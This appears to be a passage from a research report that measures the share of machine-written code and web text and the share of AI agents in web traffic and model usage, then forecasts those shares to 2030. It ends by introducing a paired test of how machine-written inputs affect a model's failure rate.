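| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniotti and colleagues | New Python functions by US contributors | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Commits in established repositories | June 2025 to August 2026 | About 6% |
| Rojas, from GitHub's data | Pull requests that an agent started | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests | To late September 2026 | 32.5% |
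| EconoTimes, on Google | New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| EconoTimes, on Sonar | Respondents' estimates of their own code, including assisted code | 2025 | 42% |
| 金融界, on Anthropic | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | September 2026 | Over 90% |

The 6% and the 40%, which look hardest to reconcile, were measured differently. The 6% covers an earlier period, comes from repositories that date from before April 2020, counts commits, and leaves out Codex. Neither figure is a share of code, and agents' pull requests tend to be larger. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese and colleagues (2026) found that agents supported 16% of 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories, and that these changed a median of 93 lines, against 52 for the rest. If the averages had the same ratio as the medians, the agent-supported pull requests would account for about 26% of the changed lines.

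### The code that an agent opens

A coding agent reads the current version of a project's files, so its exposure to machine-written code depends on which lines remain. Suppose an agent adds 900 lines to a project and a person adds 100, and the team later deletes 500 of the agent's lines. The agent's share falls from 90% of the lines added to 80% of the lines that remain.

The evidence on whether machine-written code lasts is mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits, but for OpenHands, another agent, the agent's rate was higher (1.38% against 1.03%). Reverts are too rare to show much about ordinary rewriting. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests by Claude Code underwent further changes, but they give no human figure for comparison. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026,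 *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*) found that reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents. Some agent-written code is therefore changed before it enters the codebase.

New code can also quickly outgrow the old code in a codebase. According to 金融界, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One quarter at that rate adds as much code as eleven years at the 2024 pace. If most of that code stays, the codebase becomes largely machine-written within months.

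Averages across GitHub are a poor guide to what any one agent reads, because an agent usually works in a single repository. Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 71.8% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, and in 26.5% of older ones. Their sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which may favour young projects that grew fast with an agent's help. Agents had signed more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of the newer projects with traces, compared with 21% of the older projects with traces. Projects in which agents signed over 80% of commits were very uncommon among the older ones but not among the newer ones. The same model may therefore read little machine-written code when it maintains a ten-year-old Java system, and almost nothing else when it works in a new project.

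### How coding agents perform on machine-written code

None of these studies directly compares how well an agent works on machine-written and human-written code. They help estimate s in the failure-rate formula for code, but they don't measure the gap between f_M and f_H.

The closest evidence is limited and concerns bugs. In 18 of 20 projects that Khosravani and Mockus examined, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after the project adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. Machine-written code might need more fixes, but developers also use Claude Code heavily for fixes, which made up 55.4% of its commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects.

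Another measure from the same study, however, gives some evidence that Claude Code's code is not unusually faulty. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But the measure ignores bugs that agents fixed themselves, and people and agents may work on different files. Code with few bugs can also be hard for the next agent to change.

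Machine-written code may be easier for an agent to work with than human-written code because it follows common conventions and comes with long commit messages. But it may be harder if it is repetitive or contains mistakes that no person looked at closely.

Comparing agents' success rates between projects would not show whether machine-written code affects them, because projects with a lot of it also differ in other ways. Among adopters in the data from Robbes and colleagues, newer projects use Rust about twice as often as older ones, and Java less than a quarter as often. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares agents' pull requests across 404 repositories and collects data on the age and size of each codebase. A comparison between projects would have to separate the effects of both from the effect of authorship. A cleaner test would be to have a model rewrite part of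 a human-written codebase, check that the same tests still pass, and then give an agent identical tasks in both versions.

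## Counting AI agents among a model's counterparts

A deployed model receives messages as well as files and web pages, and some of those messages come from other AI systems. Writers on the subject often confuse three counts. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for running shoes. The agent opens 30 pages on several shops' sites, and the sites record 30 automated requests. The agent's software calls the underlying model 40 times to decide its steps, although the person wrote only one message. On one site, the agent also asks the shop's chatbot about returns, and the two systems exchange six messages, one acting for the shopper and the other for the shop.

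Only that last exchange is between two AI systems. The 30 requests and most of the 40 calls would have happened even if no shop had a chatbot.

### How websites identify bots

The simplest evidence of a program's identity is the name it sends when it requests a page. Most crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages in bulk, send one, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler, but any program can send any name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers trying stolen passwords. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as the security firm Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

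Network addresses are harder to fake. If a request carries the name GPTBot but comes from an address OpenAI doesn't use, the name is probably false. Addresses are less useful for identifying agents that give no name. In a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A site can distinguish this infrastructure from a home connection, but plenty of other software runs there too. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's browser has the user's address.

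Behaviour can reveal an agent that hides its name and the fact that it is an agent. In September 2026, new traffic at a large telecom carrier grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. The traffic included sign-ins, bill reviews and devices added to shopping carts, all under the identity of an ordinary desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, most of the carrier's customers took roughly two weeks to switch, but about 98% of the new traffic was using it within 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers.

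The most reliable method is a cryptographic signature. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key, so an impostor who copies the bot's name can't forge the signature. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, verifies bots through a signature scheme called Web Bot Auth or by their IP addresses (Belson, 2025, *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*).

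Signing is voluntary, however, and few agents identify themselves. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions Arkose Labs saw between July and September had no verified identity. Muse, for example, appears as a Chrome browser. Arkose sells fraud protection, so it benefits if agents seem hard to recognize, but Cequence's telecom case supports the claim. A count of named or signed agents will therefore be far too low.

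Detection systems also block real traffic by mistake. A University of Bamberg study, cited in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), found that they partly blocked 7% to 15% of it.

A change in how bots are identified can look like a change in traffic. In June 2026, Anthropic's share of requests from bots that Cloudflare verifies jumped from under 2.53% to 12.69%. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which analyses Cloudflare's public data, attributes the jump to Cloudflare starting to verify one of Anthropic's bots. On September 24, bots' share of all requests worldwide stepped up by about two percentage points, and it also rose that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A new classification rule is a more likely cause than a sudden change in behaviour in three countries at once.

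### Why Cloudflare has two bot shares

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) specifies that bots made 57.5% of the requests Cloudflare recorded for HTML pages in June 2026. Bots made a smaller share of all web requests, 34.79% in June and 35.49% in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's analysis of Cloudflare's data.

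Most of the gap probably comes from how people and crawlers load a page. A person's browser requests the HTML, which holds the page's text and structure, and then its images, scripts and fonts. Many crawlers fetch only the HTML. Take 1,000 requests for HTML, 575 from bots and 425 from people. If each bot stops there, and each person's page view leads to r requests in total, the bot share of all requests is

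575 / (575 + 425·r)

This equals the June figure of 34.79% when r is about 2.5. Most modern pages need many more requests than that, so bots must also make many non-HTML requests. Packer (2026) found in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* that bots made 39% of Cloudflare's requests for JSON, a data format that interactive pages and programming interfaces use.

Both of Cloudflare's shares can be right, but neither is a count of AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported the HTML figure, then 57.4%, as the share belonging to "agentic bots" that search the web for chatbot users. Cloudflare encourages this reading. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announce in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, citing as evidence that more than half of traffic is non-human. Cloudflare has a commercial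 interest in the subject. In *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), it offers site owners tools to identify automated visitors, decide which to admit and charge them for access.

IBM employees were more careful in the company's *The web's top user?*. Rynne Whitnah pointed out that scrapers and search indexing make up much of the total, and that bots have long outnumbered people by such counts. Her colleague Sandi Besen added that one person's question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. A count of requests therefore overstates the number of separate parties behind them.

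### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

*Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* gives Cloudflare's definitions of three kinds of bot. Training bots collect data for AI models, search bots index pages for search engines, and agent bots act on a user's behalf, for example by fetching data or buying something. Some crawlers, such as Googlebot, serve several purposes.

In the third quarter of 2026, training accounted for 47.62% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare classified by purpose, mixed purposes for 38.86%, search for 8.26% and user actions for 3.66%. These shares depend on how Cloudflare classifies crawling. When it revised its classification, the training share for August rose from 40.15% to 48.25%, and the search share fell by the same amount.

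The 3.66% figure for user actions also looks too low. The bot that fetches pages for Claude's users made 5.72% of all verified-bot requests in September, according to TechnologyChecker. AI bots make about a third of bot requests, so it alone would account for roughly 17% of AI bot traffic. Cloudflare probably counts it under another purpose.

AI bots of all kinds seem to make up roughly a tenth of web traffic. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, attributes 35% of visits to bots and 28% of those bot visits to AI, or about 10% of all visits. Known Agents sells software for tracking AI visitors. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a similar figure from the data company 51Degrees.

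Agents that operate a browser make up a tiny part of AI bot traffic. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome, which sells protection against bots, counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026. But two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of these requests. Agentic browsers, the category in which DataDome places Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, made 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI bots.

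HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, uses a different breakdown. According to PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical*, HUMAN classified 74% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025 as training crawlers, 24% as scrapers that fetch pages in real time, and 1.7% as agents. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes a HUMAN executive as saying that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. The 2% figure is probably the same finding with the wrong denominator, since agents can't be both 1.7% of AI-driven traffic and 2% of all traffic.

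Packer's detection service gives a more direct estimate. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November 2026, 44% were bots and 0.2% were AI agents. Excluding the bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. The service counts only visitors that can run JavaScript, so it misses simple crawlers and programs that fetch a page's text for a chatbot. It has only a few dozen customers, but the low figure is more believable because Packer sells agent detection and would gain from a higher one.

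| Source | Share | Base | Period | What the firm that collected the data sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PitchBook, on Cloudflare | 57.5% automated | Requests for HTML pages | June 2026 | Website delivery, bot control, paid access |
| TechnologyChecker, on Cloudflare | 35.5% automated | All web requests | Third quarter of 2026 | The same |
| Osmonbekov, on Thales | 53% automated | Traffic that Thales observes | 2026 report | Website and data security |
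| Known Agents | 35% automated | Visits to 5,000+ sites | Latest 90 days | Agent analytics |
| Packer | 44% automated | Visitors that run JavaScript | November 2026 | Bot and agent detection |
| Packer | 0.2% AI agents | The same | November 2026 | The same |
| Pogorelec, on DataDome | About 0.7% agentic browsers | AI bot requests | September 2026 | Bot protection |
| PPC Land, on HUMAN | 1.7% AI agents | AI-driven traffic | December 2025 | Bot protection |

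Agent traffic can grow very fast even when its share is small. Osmonbekov reports that HUMAN's agentic traffic grew 7,851% in a year, though from almost nothing. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and by October HUMAN's count of agent requests was about eight times its August level, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). Muse sent 59% of these requests and OpenAI's products about 30%. One product release can therefore change the mix of agents visiting a site within weeks.

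### Who calls a model

Visits to websites are weak evidence of who uses a model. The companies that run models or pass requests to them have better data, and some of the most recent comes from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to about 70 model providers. It gives each customer one or more API keys, codes that identify where a request comes from. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that the company labels each key every month as agentic, human or mixed. The label depends on signals such as how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly requests follow one another. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) reports that OpenRouter weights and adds up seven such signals.

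On OpenRouter, agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on February 6, 2026. They used about five times as many by August and about seven times by the last week of September. In October they accounted for 76% of the platform's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

Much of this volume is repeated text, because an agent resends its whole context at every step. The provider can cache this text to avoid processing it from scratch each time, but OpenRouter still counts the tokens. In September, cached tokens made up just under 90% of agentic use, while the model's output and reasoning made up about 1%. For human keys, most tokens were new prompt tokens, and about 12% were output and reasoning.

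Agentic keys use about 700 tokens for every 100 that human keys use, but the two groups are about equal once repetition is removed. Slightly more than 70 of the 700 agentic tokens are uncached, compared with at least 62 of the 100 human tokens. The models wrote roughly 7 tokens for agentic keys for every 12 they wrote for human keys.

| Tokens in September 2026 | Human keys | Agentic keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
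| All | 100 | About 700 |
| Not cached | More than 62 | Slightly more than 70 |
| Output and reasoning | About 12 | About 7 |

Some of the growth since January also comes from repetition, because the cached share of agentic tokens was closer to 60% then. Which row to use depends on the question. A file that an agent sends 50 times can affect the model's behaviour at each of the 50 steps, so a study of what fills the context should include cached tokens. Someone who wants to know how many messages come from machines should count messages instead, which OpenRouter's token figures don't allow.

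The labels can also be wrong. A company's customer-service chatbot may use a single key for thousands of people. It calls tools often, and its requests arrive in quick succession because many people are writing at once. The scoring could therefore label it agentic even if people wrote every message to it. An agent that waits for a person's approval at each step could look human.

OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the world's model use, its chief operating officer estimates, and its customers are mostly developers. Its data largely leave out people who use ChatGPT and other consumer apps, so the agentic share of all model use is probably lower than 76%. The company sells access to models and profits when agents use more tokens, but the trend it reports is plausible. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at OpenAI, analysed that company's data in *The Shift to Agentic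 AI* and found that the number of active users of its coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

Even a perfect count of agentic calls wouldn't show how many of a model's counterparts are AI agents. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, most model calls followed a tool result, not a user's message. The software made those calls automatically, but the user was still the model's only counterpart.

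Subagents are an intermediate case. When a coding agent hands a task to a subagent, a model writes the instructions the subagent receives, so the subagent has an AI counterpart. But both act for the same user and have no conflicting interests. A test of how a model handles delegated instructions would cover this case, unlike a test of how it bargains with a stranger's agent.

Figures from other companies' interfaces need the same care. PitchBook reports that agents make 70% of the requests that Stripe, a payments company, receives through its command-line tool. Developers mostly use such a tool to set up and check their payment systems, so the figure shows that agents do much of that work. It doesn't show that agents make 70% of payments or that they are talking to another model.

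### Exchanges between agents for different parties

The closest available measurements of dealings between parties are of shopping agents. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout. The checkout share was down from about 2.5% in September because checkout requests roughly doubled while total agent requests grew 2.6 times.

Packer cites a study by Microsoft Clarity, a website analytics service, in which 25% of 5.2 million agent sessions reached checkout. This figure can be consistent with HUMAN's because HUMAN counts requests and Clarity counts sessions, each of which can include many requests. For example, if one session in four makes a single checkout request and the average session has 13 requests, checkout accounts for 1.9% of requests. Cequence, which counts visits, found that about one in seven went beyond reading and comparing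 to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account.

None of these figures is a count of completed purchases, since an agent can fill a cart and leave the payment to its user. Dollar estimates are no more useful here, because they cover all kinds of work, not only buying and selling, and they differ by a factor of more than five. Osmonbekov cites a startup, Forsy, that values the output of deployed agents at $36 billion a year. PitchBook estimates that agents now handle about 1% of the $20 trillion of work they could plausibly do, or $200 billion. The PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until somebody solves payments and liability.

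Even a reliable count of agent purchases would greatly overstate the number of exchanges between AI systems. When an agent buys shoes from an ordinary online shop, it fills in forms, and conventional software processes the order. The agent has an AI counterpart only if a model reads its messages and replies, as a sales chatbot or an automated negotiator would. Counts of infrastructure have a similar weakness. PitchBook queried 12,594 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to reach outside tools and data, but most of what these servers return could be ordinary database output.

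The number of accounts or posts on a forum built for agents, such as Moltbook, would be a poor measure of how much agents interact there. One person can run many accounts, a person can write a post that an agent's account publishes, and a post that no other agent reads is not an interaction. A more useful measure would count replies between agents with different owners, and would include the number of separate owners. Even this would not show how often a customer-service model or a scheduling assistant meets another agent in its ordinary work, because people set up these forums specifically for agents to talk.

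### From website visits to a model's counterparts

Website traffic shows little about how many AI counterparts a particular model has. A training crawler copies pages and sends no messages to any model. A browsing agent is a model reading a website, so its visits show what that model reads, not who writes to it. Sites that use a bot-protection service may also attract more bots than most, as Packer notes about both his own customers and Cloudflare's.

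Website traffic is more relevant to a model that serves a website's visitors, but even there, agents' share of visits can be a misleading estimate of their share of the model's counterparts. In an invented example, a shop's website gets a million visits a month, 55.8% from people, 44% from bots and 0.2% from AI agents. If 2% of the people, 10% of the agents and none of the bots use the shop's chatbot, it has 11,160 conversations with people and 200 with agents. Agents then make up 1.8% of its counterparts, which is nine times their share of visits and about a twenty-fifth of the bots' share. If the agents found what they needed on the shop's pages and never opened the chat, their share of counterparts would be zero with the same traffic.

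The model's own logs could settle the question if they recorded a few more facts about each conversation.

| Item in the log | What it distinguishes |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the message came through an app or a programming interface | A person typing from software that calls the model |
| Verified identity of the sending program | A known agent from an unidentified script |
| Link to the session that started this one | A subagent from an outside party |
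| The person or company each side acts for | Delegated work from dealings between parties |
| Who wrote each message | An agent's own words from a person's words that it passes on |

Providers already know which entry point a message used, and they can link a subagent to its parent when both run within the same product. They usually don't know whom an outside agent is acting for, because most agents don't declare it. A provider whose models are on both sides of an exchange could in principle identify that exchange by matching one model's output to the other's input. This would require careful privacy protection and would miss every exchange with a competitor's model.

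Where identities are missing, an operator has to infer them from behaviour with a classifier, whose errors it can measure in the same way as for machine-written text. It could have its own agents and recruited people talk to the model, then check how many of each the classifier labels correctly. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses those results to turn the share of conversations flagged as agents into an estimate of the true share. The test agents would have to include the newest products, since a classifier tuned in August 2026 had no examples of Muse to learn from, and by October Muse was sending most of the agent requests on HUMAN's network.

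The operator should report agents' share of conversations as well as their share of messages or tokens. Suppose that 95 people each send a chatbot 4 messages, and 5 agents each send 40. Agents make up 5% of the counterparts but write 200 of the 580 incoming messages, or 34%. The right value of s is 5% for a failure that can happen once per conversation, such as agreeing to a bad refund, and 34% for a failure that can happen at any reply.

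## Forecasting the shares

An operator who tests a frozen model today will rely on the results for as long as the model stays in use, so next year's shares matter as well as this year's. To forecast a share, a forecaster first defines a quantity that can be measured later, including its denominator, such as the machine-written share of crawlable pages with at least 500 characters of text. The forecaster then chooses a growth model (an assumption about how the share changes over time), gives a range that covers other reasonable models, and checks how well the same method would have done in the past. Two of the best-known forecasts on this subject never defined the quantity, so it is hard to say whether they came true.

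### "90% of online content by 2026"

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) says that a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. That report, *Facing reality?* (2022), is about deepfakes and attributes the figure to unnamed experts, who believe that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026. The footnote cites one source, the 2020 book *Deepfakes* by the author and consultant Nina Schick. The report also describes workshops with over 80 law enforcement experts, so a reader could easily assume that the number came from them.

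Schick repeated the number in articles and interviews, usually about video, and always hedged it. In *We need to talk about data*, she attributed it to "some experts" and allowed that it might be ambitious. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), she called it a "punchy stat" and moved the date to the end of the decade. Her own forecast, in Schaefer's (2021) interview *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, had no percentage. She expected it to become increasingly evident within five to seven years that AI wholly or partly generates all the content people engage with. The speaker agency Riva Media, in its biography *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives the book's prediction as over 90% by 2030.

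| Source | What the forecast covers | Share | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schick | Online video | 90% | Within five to seven years |
| Wiblin and Harris | Online audiovisual content | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| Europol | Online content | As much as 90% | 2026 |
| Axios, on Europol | Online content | 90% | 2026 |
| Riva Media, on Schick's book | Online content | Over 90% | 2030 |

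Europol may have arrived at 2026 by counting five to seven years from the book's publication, which gives 2025 to 2027. The claim later appeared in Axios with "content" in place of "video" and "would be" in place of "may be".

One of the experts may have been Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, but this is a guess because Schick named no experts in these interviews. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick praised Synthesia to Wiblin just before she quoted the 90% figure, and SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, a profile on the actors' union's website, lists the company among those she advises. Riparbelli has a clear commercial interest. He now expects the share to get close to 95% "in the coming years", which is even harder to check because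 it gives no date.

For text, the 90% claim was far too high. Visokay and colleagues put the stock share at about 24% in August 2026, and even among new English articles, Graphite found about 50%. Neither study covers video, so neither tests what Schick's experts seem to have predicted. Anyone testing it for video would first have to choose whether to count files, hours or views. They would also need a narrower definition than Europol's, which includes any media that AI has "manipulated" and could arguably cover most photos from a recent phone. Tilburg University's *Deepfakes may in time disrupt society* cites a similar expert prediction, that over 90% of online content would be "wholly or partially manipulated" within five years, but almost any outcome could fit a definition that broad.

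### When bots passed humans

In March 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, predicted that bots would overtake people on the web in 2027. On June 3 he posted that they already had, "for the first time in the Internet's history". He said he had first expected this at the end of 2027, then in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots and 42.5% people. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) reports a bot share of about 56%, with a peak of 62% that week.

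Cloudflare's own figures for HTML pages show that bots were ahead of people more than a year before he made the prediction, though it is usually described as having come true early. Belson reports that at the start of 2025, bots other than AI crawlers and Googlebot made half of all HTML requests, seven points more than people did. People therefore made about 43%, and bots of all kinds about 57%, almost the same as in June 2026. In early June 2025 that gap reached 25 points, so people made at most 37.5% of requests and bots at least 62.5%. By December 2 the human share had risen to 47%. The bot share has moved up and down since January 2025, with no clear upward trend.

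Cloudflare may have classified traffic differently in the two analyses. Prince conceded that the data were "a bit messy" and that the date of the crossover was unclear. The chart he cited also doesn't go back very far, so it may not show the earlier lead.

For all web requests, the prediction has not come true. TechnologyChecker put the bot share at 30.13% in the third quarter of 2025 and 35.49% a year later. At that pace, 5.4 points a year, bots would make half of all requests by spring 2029. At the faster pace of the latest quarter, they would reach half in early 2028, so 2027 looks too early at either pace.

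A third version of the prediction appears in OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated". It describes the prediction as being about AI bots, which make up only about a tenth of web traffic.

| What counts as passing humans | Share | When it reaches half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bots, HTML requests | 57.5% in June 2026 | Before the prediction |
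| All bots, all requests | 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026 | 2028 or 2029, if recent growth continues |
| AI bots only | Roughly a tenth | Unclear |

The make-up of the traffic gives little support to Prince's claim that agents caused the crossover. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) gives shares of 50.6% for training crawlers, the largest group, and 10.7% for search crawlers in early June. These add up to more than the 57.4% of requests that came from bots, so they must be shares of crawler traffic, not of all requests.

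### Projecting web text to 2030

The stock share of machine-written pages is a better subject for a forecast, because Visokay and colleagues define it precisely and can measure it again. They estimate 23.6% for August 2026 and an average rise of 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

The simplest growth model is a straight line. Four more years at 8.1 points a year give 23.6 + 4 × 8.1 = 56% in August 2030. The line eventually passes 100%, and it doesn't account for the flow share, which the stock share can't exceed for long.

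A second model makes the stock share s move towards a steady flow share of 50%:

ds/dt = r(0.5 − s)

Here r is the rate at which new pages renew the stock. Today's growth fixes its value: 0.081 = r × (0.5 − 0.236), so r ≈ 0.31, which means that about 27% of pages are new each year. The solution is

s(t) = 0.5 − (0.5 − 0.236) · e^(−0.31t)

and after four years s is about 42%. The 8.1 points are an average over 19 months, when the share was lower than it is now. If r is set from the share in the middle of that period, about 17%, it falls to 0.25 and the 2030 figure to 40%.

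This projection is only an illustration, because the 50% flow share comes from Graphite's sample of English articles, while the stock includes every language and kind of page. Changing the flow share changes the result by much less. A flow share of 35% gives 34% in 2030. A flow share of 100%, where AI models write every new page, gives 50%, because r has to be lower to match today's growth. The share would reach the straight line's 56% only if the flow share or the rate of renewal kept rising.

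A third model is the S-curve common in studies of how technologies spread. It multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by the same factor every year. Between January 2025 and August 2026 that factor was about 1.8, and if it stays at that level, the share reaches 77% in 2030.

One way to compare the three models is to test them on past data. The published growth rates imply that the share was about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. A forecaster with only those two values and the 50% flow share could have used each model to predict the share in August 2026.

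| Model | August 2026, predicted from January 2025 | August 2027 | August 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady 50% flow | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| Straight line | 18% | 32% | 56% |
| S-curve | 35% | 36% | 77% |
| Estimate by Visokay and colleagues | 24% | | |

Two of the three forecasts would have been about six points too low, and the S-curve would have been eleven points too high. These errors also depend on the 24% being right. In the pilot where Visokay and colleagues let detector errors drift, the August 2026 share was between 9% and 22%. If the true share was near 18%, the straight line would have been very accurate.

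The forecasts for August 2027 differ by only five percentage points, so an operator who plans to replace a model within a year can use any of them and allow for an error of several points. The forecasts for 2030 range from 42% to 77% before accounting for detector errors, which is too wide a range for planning.

A frozen model's exposure share is even more uncertain. Suppose the stock share in 2030 really is 42%. The exposure share would be 27% if search and selection halve the odds that a page the model reads is machine-written, and 59% if they double those odds. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by measuring exposure in its own logs every few months and projecting from those measurements instead.

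### Forecasts about agents

Forecasts of how many agents there will be, how much they will buy and how often they will deal with each other are harder to check than forecasts about text. An "agent" can be a product, a configured assistant, a running session or one of the dozens of subagents that a single request starts. A forecast of agent purchases could include every order in which an agent compared prices, or only those in which it paid. Firms that sell agents or tools to manage them gain from the broader count in both cases.

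A forecast of traffic gives almost no information about the number of agents unless it also gives the number of visits per task. In Prince's own example, a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites and an agent 5,000. At those rates, agents would produce half of all such visits while doing only one shopping task in a thousand. If an agent visited 20 sites, agents would have to do one task in five to produce half the visits.

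IBM sells AI consulting, but the staff it quotes are cautious about purchasing by agents. Ambhi Ganesan, who works in that consulting business, calls shopping by agents a "holy grail promise" and expects changes in online advertising to have an effect sooner. Forecasts can also confuse exchanges between agents with page visits, as Thubron does in describing an internet of "bots talking to bots".

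No one can know much about agents' share of visitors in 2030, because it depends heavily on how fast the number of agents grows. Packer's detection service counted about one agent for every 280 people in November 2026. If the number of people stays constant and the number of agents doubles every year, agents will make up 5% of the total after four years. If the number of agents grows fivefold every year, they will make up 69%, and if it grows tenfold, 97%. Companies have recently reported some growth rates higher than all three. Belson found that crawling in response to users' questions grew more than 15-fold in 2025, though from a very low base.

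After one year, the same three growth rates give a share between 0.7% and 3.5%. The eightfold rise in agent requests around Muse's launch suggests that one popular product could push the share above that range.

Computing capacity is easier to estimate than agent traffic, but the two can grow at very different rates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity limits how much work agents can do at once, but some of it may be idle, each task may use more tokens, and a coding agent can work all day without visiting a website or writing to anyone outside the project. For example, if capacity grows 4.6-fold while tokens per task double and the share of capacity used for web tasks halves, the number of web tasks grows by only 15%. Traffic could also outgrow capacity if agents became more efficient. Agents' share of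 a model's counterparts depends, too, on how many people use the model, which capacity estimates don't measure.

### What could slow growth

Weak search rankings give publishers less reason to produce machine-written articles. An article from UTS (2026), an Australian university, cites a finding by the agency Graphite that such articles make up 14% of those that rank in Google, compared with about half of new ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage, since Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT. AI assistants may filter out fewer machine-written articles. Graphite concludes that these articles largely don't appear in ChatGPT either, but Druck and Smith, also from Graphite, found that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were machine-written. If publishers come to depend more on assistants than on Google, the flow share could start rising again.

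Blocking mainly affects automated requests. Belson reports that among the 10,000 most popular domains, AI crawlers are the bots that sites most often ban completely in robots.txt, a file that lists where crawlers may go. Crawlers can ignore this file, but a login is harder to get around. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article described restricting a long-running message board to registered users because crawlers kept knocking it offline.

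That board's posts are presumably mostly human-written, so blocking can slow bot traffic while raising the machine-written share of what models read. Blocking can also distort measurements of that share. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is among the most frequently banned, and if human-written sites ban it more often than other sites do, estimates based on its pages will rise even when the web hasn't changed.

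Charging for access would most affect agents that read many pages. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* page advertises a waiting list for a service that lets site owners charge for any page or dataset. If each page cost a tenth of a cent, for example, five pages would cost half a cent and 5,000 would cost $5, so developers would have a reason to make their agents more selective. That could greatly reduce requests without reducing the number of agents or purchases. It is unclear how widely sites will charge. Rynne Whitnah of IBM expects more paywalls but says nobody has yet worked out how agents should pay the sites they take content from.

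## Testing how machine-written inputs change a model's output

The failure-rate formula requires the gap between a model's failure rate on machine-written inputs (f_M) and its failure rate on human-written inputs (f_H). A paired substitution test changes only who wrote the text, so it measures how much of that gap comes from authorship.

### How a paired test works

The tester takes a text known to be human-written and has a language model write a second version from the same facts. The model under test then receives both versions. If the model has to choose between them, the tester measures how often it picks the machine-written one, and 50% means no preference. If the model instead does the same task with each version separately, the difference between its failure rates estimates f_M − f_H with the facts held constant.

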